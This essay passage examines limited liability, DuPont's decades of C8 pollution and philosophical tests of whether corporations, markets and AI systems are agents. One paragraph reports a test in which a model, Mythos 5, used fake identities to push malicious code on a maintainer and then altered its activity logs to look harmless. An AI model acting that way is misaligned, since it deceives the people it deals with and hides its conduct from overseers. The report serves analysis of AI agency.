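If the paint company fails, its shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but creditors normally can't take their houses. Britain made this protection, called limited liability, generally available in 1855. It lets thousands of strangers finance a railway or a factory without checking how its managers spend every pound or whether the other investors can pay their debts. It also means that people other than the shareholders bear any losses that exceed the company's assets.

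Suppose the company is worth $10 million. It can save $2 million by using cheaper storage tanks, which have a 5 percent chance of leaking and doing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million, so the tanks make society $3 million worse off on average. If they leak, the company pays out everything it has, which is now $12 million, and the victims bear the other $88 million.

| Millions of dollars | No leak (95%) | Leak (5%) | Average |
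|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' wealth with the safe tanks | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Owners' wealth with the cheap tanks | 12 | 0 | 11.4 |
| Victims' uncompensated loss with the cheap tanks | 0 | 88 | 4.4 |

The owners gain $1.4 million on average and the victims lose $4.4 million. With these figures, the cheap tanks are profitable for the owners of any company worth less than $38 million. A richer company has more to lose, but it can put the tanks in a subsidiary that owns little else. A bank that lends to the company can charge more interest or insist on better tanks, but the neighbours usually have no contract with the company. Compulsory insurance would help, because a premium that covered the full risk would cost at least $5 million, more than the cheap tanks save.

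The delegation problem may protect a company's neighbours from a dangerous gamble. A shareholder with money in fifty companies can afford to lose one, but a manager who would lose her job if the company failed may refuse the gamble, even though it would benefit the owners.

### DuPont and C8

Limited liability does not explain every case of profitable harm. The American chemical company DuPont polluted the drinking water around one of its plants for decades, even though it could afford to compensate the people it harmed and had an excellent reputation to protect. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents from lawsuits to investigate why.

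From 1951, DuPont used a chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon in West Virginia. By 2003, the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of C8. DuPont's chief toxicologist had found by the early 1960s that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that C8 accumulated in the body and did not break down. In 1981, after its supplier, 3M, found birth defects in rats exposed to C8, DuPont monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with the chemical. Two of the babies had defects in their eyes and nostrils. The company moved women out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours.

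In 1984, DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from around the plant and found C8 in it. That May, the heads of nine business units met with scientific and legal staff to consider three options: stop using the chemical, incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. The executives understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they decided to carry on, and the company more than doubled its production.

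The documents do not clearly show that senior managers consciously decided to harm people. A memo about the meeting left out important findings and recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard. But managers knew enough to investigate further, and they avoided doing so. In 1991, when the company's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

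### Why polluting could be profitable

According to the 1984 memo, the incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales put the total cost at $18.8 million in 1984 terms. They estimated the harm to people's health at $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts. The incinerator would therefore have saved society far more than it cost.

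This harm mattered to the shareholders only if DuPont would have to pay for it, and a distant payment costs less than an immediate one because the company can invest the money in the meantime. In 2017, DuPont settled 3,500 lawsuits for about $670 million. Discounted at 9.8 percent a year, the return on safe government debt in 1984, that settlement was worth about $31 million at the time of the meeting. Shapira and Zingales value all the legal sanctions up to 2017 at about $100 million in 1984 terms.

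DuPont's expected penalty was 100 million dollars times the chance that it would ever have to pay. Skipping the incinerator was profitable if the expected penalty was less than 18.8 million dollars, that is, if the chance of paying was below about 19 percent.

Shapira and Zingales think the chance was lower than that, because it took a series of lucky events to hold DuPont to account. Through a family connection, farmers whose cattle had died found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's own lawyers had written unguarded emails. A court had just allowed people in West Virginia to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they could prove an injury. The farmers' lawyer and his colleagues then spent $70 million from a settlement on a large health study instead of distributing the money. If each of these four events had an independent 50 percent chance, the chance of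 all four was about 6 percent.

This calculation probably makes discovery look too unlikely. Almost any sequence of events looks unlikely in hindsight, and the truth might have come out in another way. The farmers' lawyer first learned about C8 because 3M announced it would stop making the chemical, after one of 3M's employees had reported concerns to the regulator. Nobody knows how likely DuPont's executives thought discovery was, so the study shows only that polluting could have been the profitable choice.

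The effect of delay is clearer. If DuPont had paid every penalty ten years earlier, the total would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of paying had been below 7.4 percent.

Regulators had little chance of stopping the pollution sooner. The 1976 federal law, which DuPont helped to shape, treated chemicals already in use as safe unless there was evidence of substantial risk, and the companies held most of the evidence. The executives also had little reason to fear for their own reputations. By 2003, when the press began covering the story, 19 of DuPont's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired, and the coverage did not name the business executives responsible. Most directors had also been eligible for bonuses that depended on the company's earnings, so they could have made the same choice whether they were serving the shareholders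 or themselves.

The policy outlasted the people who chose it. When 3M stopped supplying C8 in the early 2000s, DuPont began making the chemical itself.

Shapira and Zingales doubt that larger fines alone would prevent such cases, because raising fines would also give companies more reason to hide evidence. They recommend rewarding employees who report pollution and charging companies compound interest on damages so that they gain less by delaying.

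### Settlements since 2017

In 2015, shortly before the first major trial, DuPont moved the business that had used C8 into a new company, Chemours. DuPont still bears part of the liability. Under a 2021 agreement, Chemours is paying half of a recent settlement with North Carolina, and DuPont and Corteva, another company formed from the old DuPont, are paying the rest, according to Chemical Processing's *Chemours, DuPont and Corteva Reach $455M PFAS Settlement with North Carolina*.

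The three companies agreed in 2025 to pay New Jersey up to $2 billion over pollution by PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes C8, according to CBS News' *Chemours to pay $450 million in first federal settlement over PFAS*. The $450 million federal settlement followed in June 2026. Only $22.5 million of it is a civil penalty, and most of the rest will pay for clean water and pollution controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. says chemical maker Chemours to pay $450 million* (2026). North Carolina announced a settlement in September 2026 worth $590 million, including a reserve fund. The National Law Review's *Tar Heel State Secures $590M from DuPont for PFAS* also reports that the state had already obtained $1.2 billion in 2019, and that over 100,000 residents are still suing.

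The table converts these sums to 1984 values at the same 9.8 percent, as if the companies had paid everything at once.

| Settlement | Amount (million dollars) | Value in 1984 (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, 2019 | 1,200 | 46 |
| New Jersey, 2025 | up to 2,000 | 43 |
| Federal government, 2026 | 450 | 9 |
| North Carolina, 2026 | 590 | 12 |

The settlements also cover other plants and chemicals, so only part of the money relates to the 1984 decision. Even if all of it did, the $4.2 billion would add only about $110 million to the penalty in 1984 terms. Polluting would still have been profitable if the chance of paying was below about 9 percent.

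In 2025, a federal judge ordered Chemours to stop discharging illegal levels of PFAS and other chemicals into the Ohio River from the same West Virginia plant.

### Kuipers on corporations as intelligent agents

Kuipers would describe the 1984 meeting as an artificial agent making a decision. He argues that a corporation stores knowledge in its files and in the minds of its staff, and reasons through its business procedures. One person makes a proposal, and others check it against the company's goals before anyone acts. He considers a large corporation an agent separate from even its most powerful member, and cites Apple, which forced out its founder Steve Jobs in 1985 and carried on without him.

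Jensen and Meckling took the opposite view. They regarded a firm as a set of contracts among people with conflicting aims, and thought it behaved more like a market than an individual. Both descriptions fit DuPont fairly well. The executives weighed options against a common goal, as Kuipers's account predicts, but some important findings were left out of the memo. Philosophers have proposed stricter tests of agency than the textbook definition Kuipers uses.

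Kuipers does not think corporations are people. He doubts they are conscious, and notes that without feelings such as shame or guilt, they cannot have a conscience. They also have advantages over people, since they need not die and can accumulate wealth indefinitely. They can split, merge and own one another, which makes it harder to assign responsibility.

Kuipers wants corporations to accept moral duties beyond obeying the law, and to treat people as neighbours rather than as instruments or obstacles. He argues that this is in their long-term interest, because they depend on a healthy society and environment. Competition might eventually favour responsible companies, but he thinks waiting for it would do too much harm. He also suggests that companies find ways to use their members' moral sense instead of subordinating it to profit. He admits in his slides on the same argument that nobody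 yet knows how to make corporations share responsibility for society.

The DuPont figures weaken his appeal to long-term interest. At ordinary interest rates, a penalty 33 years away has little effect on a decision today, even for an investor who plans to keep her shares that long. Relying on members' moral sense looks more promising, but DuPont's medical department had already raised the alarm. Its concern would have made more difference if the doctors could have halted production, or warned the regulator without risking their jobs.

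### How well do firms pursue profit?

Many firms are not very good at maximising profit. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues arranged free management advice for large textile firms near Mumbai and reported in 2013 that better practices raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year. In 2019, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow found that most large American food and drugstore chains charge nearly the same prices in rich and poor neighbourhoods. They estimated that this costs the median chain $16 million a year in profit.

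Managers also use their freedom to serve their own interests. In a 2003 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that after American states made hostile takeovers harder, wages rose, companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and profitability fell. They suggested that many managers would rather have a quiet life than expand their companies.

This evidence counts against picturing a corporation as a relentless maximiser, but a company can do serious harm without maximising profit. DuPont's executives only had to give profit more weight than the neighbours' health when they chose between three options.

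Most companies probably do more good than harm. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept about 2 percent of the value of their innovations, while most of the rest went to consumers. Muller and colleagues found only seven American industries whose air pollution damage clearly outweighed their value added. In a 2022 survey cited by Shapira and Zingales, 47 percent of leading financial economists said that maximising profit does not create significant costs for outsiders, and 30 percent said that it does, though the survey measured economists' opinions rather than the costs themselves.

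Shapira and Zingales value DuPont's profits from using C8 to make Teflon at about $1.1 billion in 1984 terms, roughly three times their deliberately low estimate of the damage to health. By this simple measure, even Teflon did more good than harm, but DuPont could have kept those profits and prevented much of the damage for less than $19 million.

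## Which of these systems are agents

When DuPont's executives decided in 1984 to keep using C8, it seems natural to say that DuPont decided too. Nobody decided that rice should cost 1,000 dollars a tonne in 2008, and saying that the rice market did would only be a figure of speech. People harmed by an agent can bargain with it or threaten it, but a process without aims changes only when somebody changes the conditions behind it. The textbook definition of an agent that Kuipers used is too broad to make this distinction, because even a thermostat meets it. Other tests give different answers about institutions and AI systems.

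### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett based his test on prediction. An engineer could in principle predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits or its program, but an opponent does better to assume that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then work out which move would help it win. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance, and he counted anything that people can "usefully and voluminously" predict this way as an intentional system.

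The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, objects that this seems to make agency depend on the observer. He prefers to treat successful prediction as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive but doesn't give her that ability.

List would also say that a system makes choices only if this explains its behaviour clearly better than an account without choices. It is simpler to say that a thermostat's switch closes when the temperature drops than that the thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" it is at 18. He treats a chess computer the same way, because its program fixes one move for every position. That case is less clear, since the rule for choosing the move depends on how the program scores positions, and List acknowledges that the goal may still be there under another name.

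### List and Pettit's three conditions

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and the philosopher Philip Pettit instead define an agent by what happens inside it. They set three conditions, which Dai quotes in full in *Beyond Personhood* (2024). An agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how it requires things to be, and the ability to process both so that it acts to change its surroundings when they do not match what it requires. Their simplest example is a robot that looks for fallen cylinders on a table and sets them upright.

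A company seems to meet these conditions, since its accounts describe how things are and its budget sets out how they should be. But managers wrote both documents, so the beliefs and aims might belong only to them. List and Pettit's answer starts from the discursive dilemma, a puzzle about voting.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. Under the law, he does if there was a valid contract (P) and his work was poor (Q).

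| | P: valid contract | Q: poor work | P and Q: he owes damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. Ben thinks the work was fine, and Carla thinks the contract was invalid, so both reject the claim for damages. But if the court follows the majority on every question, it finds that the contract was valid, that the work was poor and that the builder owes nothing, and these findings are inconsistent under the law.

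A court has to give reasons that support its ruling, so it cannot adopt the majority view on all three questions. It could vote only on P and Q and draw the conclusion from them. The builder would then have to pay, although two of the three judges think he should not. Or it could vote only on damages and rule for the builder, but then it would have to reject P or Q, each of which most of the judges accept. Either way, the court adopts a view that most of its members reject.

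If the law set three requirements for damages and each judge rejected a different one, every requirement would still pass by two votes to one. A court that decided by these votes would award damages that all three judges considered unjustified.

Better voting rules do not remove the problem. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that for questions linked in this way, no rule can meet all of these conditions: it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, gives every member equal weight, settles each question in the same way and only by the members' opinions on that question, and always produces a complete and consistent set of answers. A group that must be consistent therefore has to drop at least one of the other conditions. For instance, it might let its earlier findings settle a later question without a vote.

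Someone who wants to predict such a group therefore needs to know what it has already committed itself to, as well as what its members think. List and Pettit infer that the group has attitudes of its own. They use the term "group agent" for an organised collective that forms such attitudes and acts on them as a unit. A group agent does not need a mind separate from its members. *Group agency and social ontology* describes group agency as having "individualistic" foundations. If all the members kept the same opinions and followed the same procedure, the group's view would stay the same.

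### The individualist reply

Many philosophers think this inference goes too far. When Peter French argued that a corporation's chain of command and decision rules combine individuals' acts into a decision of the corporation itself, the ethicist Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the members. He held that a corporation has intentions only in an "as if" sense, because it has no conscious mind for them to reside in. Fourie (2026) summarises both sides in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. Soon after the Second World War, the philosopher H. D. Lewis made a related moral objection, that respect for individuals means recognising that only they act and answer for what they do.

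On this view, Ana, Ben and Carla agreed on a procedure, voted and signed a ruling, and "the court found for the customer" is shorthand for what they did. One can also explain joint action without a group agent by studying how individuals align their intentions. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts an account of this kind, based on Michael Tomasello's work in developmental psychology, with List and Pettit's.

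List and Pettit can accept that nothing happened in the courtroom beyond what three people did. They disagree with the individualists about whether anyone could do without the shorter description. Someone can easily describe three judges' votes and procedure, but nobody could do the same for a company with 50,000 employees. List argues that social scientists cannot understand what firms, courts and states do unless they treat these institutions as having goals. Velasquez could accept this as a practical point and still deny that a corporation has real beliefs, mainly because it lacks a conscious mind. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether agency requires consciousness.

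The discursive dilemma shows that a consistent group can hold views that its members do not share, but in practice many groups are inconsistent. During Robodebt, one Australian department held legal advice that income averaging might be unlawful while another used averages to demand money.

### Kenton and colleagues' causal test

An experimenter can also test whether a system is an agent by changing the effects of its actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would probably change it if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

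In the example used to illustrate the test, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese has a 90 percent chance of being on the right and is otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent. If it goes left, the chance is 30 percent.

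Suppose the experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. The figures swap, so a mouse that has had time to learn the change should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. Its choice depends on how its movements affect its chance of getting cheese, which is evidence that it is trying to get the cheese and does not simply like turning right.

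A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning similarly, because the training process adapts to what actions do, while the program it produces generally does not adapt after training. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

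The result also depends on which variables the investigator records. One common training technique uses two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how good they are. In a detailed model these count as two agents with different goals, and in a simpler model of the same system they count as one. The method for identifying agents also wrongly merges a person and a robot into a single agent if they share exactly the same goal. It would likewise treat a company as one agent if every employee wanted only the company's profit, but employees have other goals too, which is why the delegation problem exists.

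### Beer's maxim and Alexander's objection

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and cyberneticist, judged what a system is for by its observed results. His 1979 maxim was that "the purpose of a system is what it does". *A Constructivist's View of POSIWID* (Harish, 2022) quotes his reason, that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it "consistently fails to do". Beer once waited a long time for car repairs because the manufacturer kept moving spare parts between garages. The company might have seen this as a way to avoid tying up money in stock, but to Beer, as a customer, it was a system for not supplying spare parts.

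In April 2025, Scott Alexander objected on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to Stafford Beer's maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does." By that maxim, he wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses is to emit carbon dioxide. He argued that the hospital is trying to cure everyone but cancer is hard to cure, and that the buses' emissions are a side effect.

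Readers replied that Beer dealt with managers who defended failing systems by repeating what the systems were supposed to achieve. They argued that people who know a system's results and carry on have in effect accepted them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander agreed that a persistent failure can indicate a hidden purpose, but said it can also come from a hard problem or a compromise between opposing groups. He pointed out that Iran's intelligence agency keeps failing to stop Israeli infiltration, yet someone who knows the agency is trying to stop it will predict its behaviour better, for example by expecting it to question security staff. Dennett could have made the same argument. Alexander did grant that talk of "purpose" makes sense for a system that nobody designed.

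The causal test can distinguish a purpose from a side effect, which Beer's maxim cannot. The bus operator would probably run the same routes if its buses stopped emitting carbon dioxide, but would change them if its passengers moved to another district. The test can also reveal an aim that an organisation does not admit to. England's slowest ambulance services improved only once their eight-minute target counted towards their star ratings, which suggests that the ratings influenced them more than the target itself.

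### Where the tests disagree

The table applies all four tests to systems from earlier examples. The benefits department is the one that ran Robodebt. The flight-booking agent is the program that arranges the trip to Lisbon, assumed here to run on a current language model.

| | Intentional stance | List and Pettit's conditions | Causal test | Purpose under Beer's maxim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice market | Adds little | Not met | Depends on what the investigator records | Moving rice to whoever pays most |
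| Benefits department | Useful | Mostly met | Passes for some aims | Collecting debts, true and false |
| DuPont | Useful | Met | Passes | Making Teflon, profit and pollution |
| Thermostat | Works, but a simpler account does too | Met in a minimal way | Fails without its designers | Holding a temperature |
| Flight-booking agent | Useful | Probably met | Probably passes during a task | Booking whatever it books |

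Beer's maxim gives everything in the table a purpose, so it is no help in finding agents.

A market adjusts to events but does not, as a unit, have a view of the world. The price of rice carries information about scarcity, which one could call a representation. But nothing in the market specifies how much rice people should grow or eat, so the market fails List and Pettit's second condition. Saying that the market "wants" something adds little to an explanation based on supply and demand.

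The causal test is harder to apply to a market because the result can depend on what the investigator records. In the earlier example, output settled at 80 units, the quantity with the largest total gain. If demand fell so that the keenest buyer would pay only 60, output would drop to 40, which would again be the best quantity. An investigator who recorded only output and total gain might conclude that the market was an agent trying to maximise the gain. But if the government taxed the product at 60 a unit even though it caused no pollution, output would fall from 80 to 20, while the total gain, including the tax revenue, would still be largest at 80. The sellers are responding to their own profits, and the large total gain was a by-product. An investigator who recorded those profits would find many separate agents rather than one.

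The benefits department adapted only to some pressures. It gave up one woman's debt rather than defend averaging in court, but it carried on when community organisations warned about false debts. It seems to have responded more to the threat of a ruling than to whether the debts were accurate. It meets List and Pettit's conditions less clearly than DuPont does, because different officials knew different things, whereas DuPont's executives weighed their options together.

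Even corporations adapt less than the firms in economics textbooks. Some American retail chains charge nearly uniform prices despite differences between their customers. This makes them rather clumsy agents, but they would still raise prices if their costs doubled.

A language model fits List and Pettit's conditions fairly easily, according to Dai. Its weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity while it processes a prompt can serve as representations. The user's instruction and the later stages of training supply the motivation, and it acts by producing text. It is less clear whether it has stable beliefs, since its answer to a question may change when the question is reworded. List cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found units inside language models that reliably track places and dates. He treats whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical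 question.

The flight-booking agent does better on the causal test than the frozen programs Kenton and colleagues had in mind. Its weights do not change while it works, but it reads new information. If it reads on the airline's website that pressing "reserve" now charges the card at once, it can compare other fares first. Fourie describes a more alarming case, disclosed by the UK's AI Security Institute. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake identities and tried to get a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. This sequence is hard to explain without assuming a goal, though one incident is weak evidence that a model has the same goals across tasks.

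Stricter theories exclude language models. Some philosophers require an agent to maintain itself as living things do, and Farrell and Shalizi deny that AI systems are agents for other reasons.

### Degrees and kinds of agency

Systems that qualify as agents can still differ greatly, which a yes-or-no classification doesn't show. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agents along four dimensions. Autonomy runs from 0, for a system that can only do what its user dictates, to 5, for one that needs no oversight. Efficacy, also from 0 to 5, combines how much a system can change with whether it acts in a simulation, through people, or directly on physical objects. A system with limited powers over physical objects scores 3, the same as one with intermediate powers that acts only through people. Goal complexity runs from having no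 goal to being able to create new goals without limit. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle.

On these scales, the flight-booking agent has an autonomy of about 3 if it asks before paying and 4 if it normally pays by itself. Its goal complexity is about 3, because it breaks the trip into smaller tasks. Its efficacy is harder to score, because it spends real money without a person in between but moves no physical object. The score would change if its developers gave the same model different tools, so rating the model alone could mislead a regulator.

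Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed the scales for AI, but the rice market shows why it helps to keep them separate. Nobody directs the market and its effects are enormous, but its goal complexity is 0. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that something without a goal is not an agent, so a system can have great power over people's lives without being one.

Fourie asks what type of agency a system might have rather than how much. His typology combines three distinctions: moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. Legal agency here means the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. This requires more than legal personhood, since a newborn baby has rights but cannot sign a contract.

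| Nature | Mode | Bearer | Example | Fourie's classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Individual | Human | An adult who makes a promise | Conventional |
| Legal | Individual | Human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Legal | Collective | Non-human | A corporation that sues | Conventional |
| Moral | Collective | Human | A nation blamed for a war | Contested |
| Legal | Collective | Human | A people that owes reparations | Contested |
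| Moral | Collective | Non-human | A corporation blamed for pollution | Contested |
| Legal | Individual | Non-human | An AI system liable for damage | Controversial |
| Moral | Individual | Non-human | An AI system blamed for damage | Controversial |

A corporation is thus ordinarily a legal agent, but whether it is also a moral agent is disputed. Fourie thinks current AI systems are unlikely to be moral agents, but he argues that lawyers can consider whether AI systems should be legal agents without first settling the moral question. The rice market is not in the table because nobody can sue it or sign a contract with it.

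### Corporations and AI as one phenomenon

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, describes corporations and AI systems as similar phenomena, in that both are non-human, goal-directed agents that can make a difference to society. A corporation is made of people and an AI system of electronics, but he thinks this doesn't settle whether they are agents, any more than being made of mindless cells settles whether a human is one. He also argues that both can have free will in a modest sense, if the best explanation of what they do is that they had alternatives and acted as they did because of their aims.

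*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), which discusses legal personality for AI, stresses that people can ultimately trace a corporation's decisions to human beings, whereas an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers. The decisions at DuPont's 1984 meeting could be traced to people, although it took lawsuits and decades to bring the documents out. This difference doesn't refute List, because a system can be an agent whether or not outsiders can trace its decisions. But investigators who can question a company's managers may have no equivalent for an AI system.

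### Consciousness and responsibility

List treats consciousness as neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of agency he has in mind. A system could pursue goals without any experience, and another could in principle have experiences without being able to choose or control anything. In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2016), he tentatively argues that group agents are not conscious, though he accepts that they are agents. Kuipers can therefore consistently doubt that corporations are conscious and claim that they are agents.

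Moral responsibility requires more than agency. Dai quotes three further conditions from List and Pettit. The agent must face a choice between something good and something bad, be able to understand and judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. List suggests that great apes probably make choices but largely lack the capacity for moral judgment.

DuPont arguably met all three conditions in 1984. Its neighbours' health was at stake, its medical department understood enough to want to stop, and it could have paid for the incinerator. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that organised groups of this kind can bear responsibility of their own, which matters when the blame individuals deserve falls short of the harm. Holding DuPont responsible need not excuse the executives who chose to carry on.

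Dai doubts that language models meet the control condition for many kinds of harm. A model may correctly represent one outcome as better than another and still be unable to bring about the better one. She also discusses a more demanding idea of agency, drawn from the philosopher Charles Taylor, that requires acting on desires of one's own. AI systems do not qualify as agents on this view. Dai concludes that people should treat an AI system's ethical behaviour as the outcome of a political process and ask whether that process was legitimate.

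## The case for classing AI with markets and bureaucracies

Farrell and Shalizi deny that AI systems are agents for a reason that none of these tests examines. They think a large language model, like a price or a census category, is the wrong kind of thing to be an agent. They developed this argument with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, and published it in *Science* as *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). A year later, Farrell and Shalizi applied it to government in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

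### From village gossip to language models

Farrell and Shalizi start their argument with the limits of the human mind, a premise they borrow from Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, political science and early AI research. Simon held that people usually settle for a good enough choice because they can't take in enough of the world to find the best one. People in a village can learn most of what they need to know about one another through gossip, but that isn't possible in a country of millions, so people there need summaries that leave out nearly all the detail.

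Prices, official categories and votes are all lossy summaries. Farrell and colleagues add that they are "uninvertible", meaning nobody can work backwards from the summary to the detail. If a party wins 52 percent of the vote, it can form a government, but no one can tell from that figure why any particular person voted as she did.

Farrell and colleagues argue that a language model is a lossy summary of a body of text, because it can't store everything it has processed and keeps mainly the patterns. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, describes the model's answer to a prompt as a sample of the text that would probably follow it. For example, "Dear hiring manager" would probably be followed by a job application. Farrell and colleagues say that someone who uses a chatbot to write such a letter is really dealing, through a machine, with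 thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers whom developers paid to rate the model's answers.

They conclude that language models belong with markets and bureaucracies rather than with intelligent agents. An agent perceives a changing world, acts on it, updates its understanding of it and forms new goals. They think that large models do none of this and that more data and computing power won't change that. Shalizi goes further and denies that language models have goals even in the sense that a thermostat does. He thinks fearing that they will grow into uncontrollable minds is about as sensible as fearing that a library's card catalogue will run wild.

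The premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. Farrell and Shalizi point out that animals also depend on lossy summaries. Macaques signal submission to one another, and the signals give the troop a rough record of who would beat whom, which each monkey uses to decide whether to fight. Macaques are still agents, so to conclude that language models are not, the argument needs the further premise that a model is only a summary.

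Shalizi concedes in a footnote that developers can train a model to produce a different range of text from the one it learned from, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback aims to do this to some extent. A model trained this way no longer summarises only what people wrote, because training has also made it more likely to produce text that earned a reward.

### Grain grading in Chicago

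Farrell and Shalizi propose comparing AI with older social technologies by asking what information each loses when it summarizes, and who gains or loses power as a result. Their example comes from the historian William Cronon's account of the nineteenth-century grain trade in Chicago. Traders there sorted grain into a few broad grades, so a distant buyer could order a grade without inspecting the load. Honest traders benefited, but so did the owners of the grain elevators, the large warehouses that bought from farmers.

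Suppose wheat that scores 80 or more for quality counts as first grade and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while wheat that scores from 70 to 79 sells for 90 cents. A grain elevator owner buys 1,000 bushels that score 90 from one farmer for $1,000, and 1,000 bushels that score 70 from another for $900. He mixes the two loads, which brings the average score to 80, and sells all 2,000 bushels as first grade for $2,000, making $100 without improving any of the wheat.

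The owner gains the $100 because the grades leave out detail. If the price had risen by a cent for each point, the first farmer would have received $1,100 and the owner would have gained nothing by mixing. Finer grading would have cost more, however. Many farmers felt that someone was cheating them but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked like a technical matter.

Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to create similar losers. Developers train statistical models to do well on average, accepting worse results in rare cases, and the model may fail to flag those cases. Farrell and Shalizi cite Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who observed in 2019 that an official can use a strange case to rethink what the policy means, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned. A clerk who met Maria's nephews might at least have noticed that the form didn't fit. The political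 scientist Daniel Berliner found a related problem in the software that agencies use to sort public comments. It groups common opinions well but tends to miss the rare comment that contains something new.

People harmed by AI may also find it harder to object than the farmers did. A farmer could learn the grading rules, but often nobody can say which details a language model has discarded.

Power can shift in the other direction too. Language models can combine records scattered across many offices, and Farrell and Shalizi think this could help officials serve the public better. Critics fear it would also expose parts of people's lives that the state has never been able to piece together.

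### What they expect inside government

Some enthusiasts hope AI will carry out leaders' orders without the distortions that human staff introduce. Dean Ball, who later drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in 2025 that a chief executive would be able to say "jump" and millions of AI agents would ask "how high?"

Farrell and Shalizi doubt that the distortions would disappear. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by economic growth, among other measures, and officials have responded by manipulating the figures, much as their predecessors inflated harvest reports. If the leaders ask a language model to assess a province instead, its officials can have their staff write documents that lead the model to a flattering conclusion. Farrell and Shalizi don't predict who would win this contest, but they expect the outcome to depend on the technology, how governments use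 it and how people respond.

They also argue that some government decisions have no best answer for AI to find. During the Second World War, the War Production Board had to divide American industry's output between the armed forces and civilians. Suppose a factory can make either 100 army trucks and 20 civilian ones, or 70 army trucks and 60 civilian ones. If a civilian truck counts for as much as an army truck, the second plan is better, by 130 to 120. If it counts for half as much, the first plan is better, by 110 to 100. The plans are equal when a civilian truck is worth three-quarters of an army truck, and no calculation can show whether it is worth more or less than that. An official could ask a language model to decide, but there would be no agreed way to measure whether it had decided well.

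Both arguments are convincing, but neither depends on AI being a social technology. Officials would try to manipulate an artificial agent just as they would a summary, and an agent would have no better way to find the true value of a civilian truck. The truck example also applies to human officials, who have to choose without a formula. It weakens the hope that AI will take politics out of government, but it doesn't show whether AI could make such choices as well as people do.

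Farrell and Shalizi make one "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than either critics fear or supporters hope. They decline to test their approach against the view that AI will become a superhuman mind. They write that such a test would favour them unfairly, because a detailed description is more likely to be accurate than a simplified argument, though often less useful.

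### From a summary to a system that acts

A card catalogue does nothing until a reader consults it and decides which book to fetch. In an artificial agent, software takes over much of the reader's role. It sends the model a task, carries out the action described in the model's answer, adds the result to the model's input text and prompts the model for the next action.

When a program books a trip to Lisbon, its model only continues a text at each step, but over a hundred steps the whole system can switch to another airline if a website fails and stop once it has a ticket. A model that is a lossy summary can therefore be part of a system that acts towards a goal.

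Farrell and Shalizi would probably doubt how far such a system can get. They argue that language models do not optimise anything themselves, even though developers use optimisation to train them. They also cite 2026 research by Alexander Hägele and colleagues for the claim that models become "hot messes" the longer they reason. If that is right, a long task should tend to end in confusion.

### The July 2026 break-in

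In July 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses in software. It intended the agents to work without contact with one another. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, later investigated what happened.

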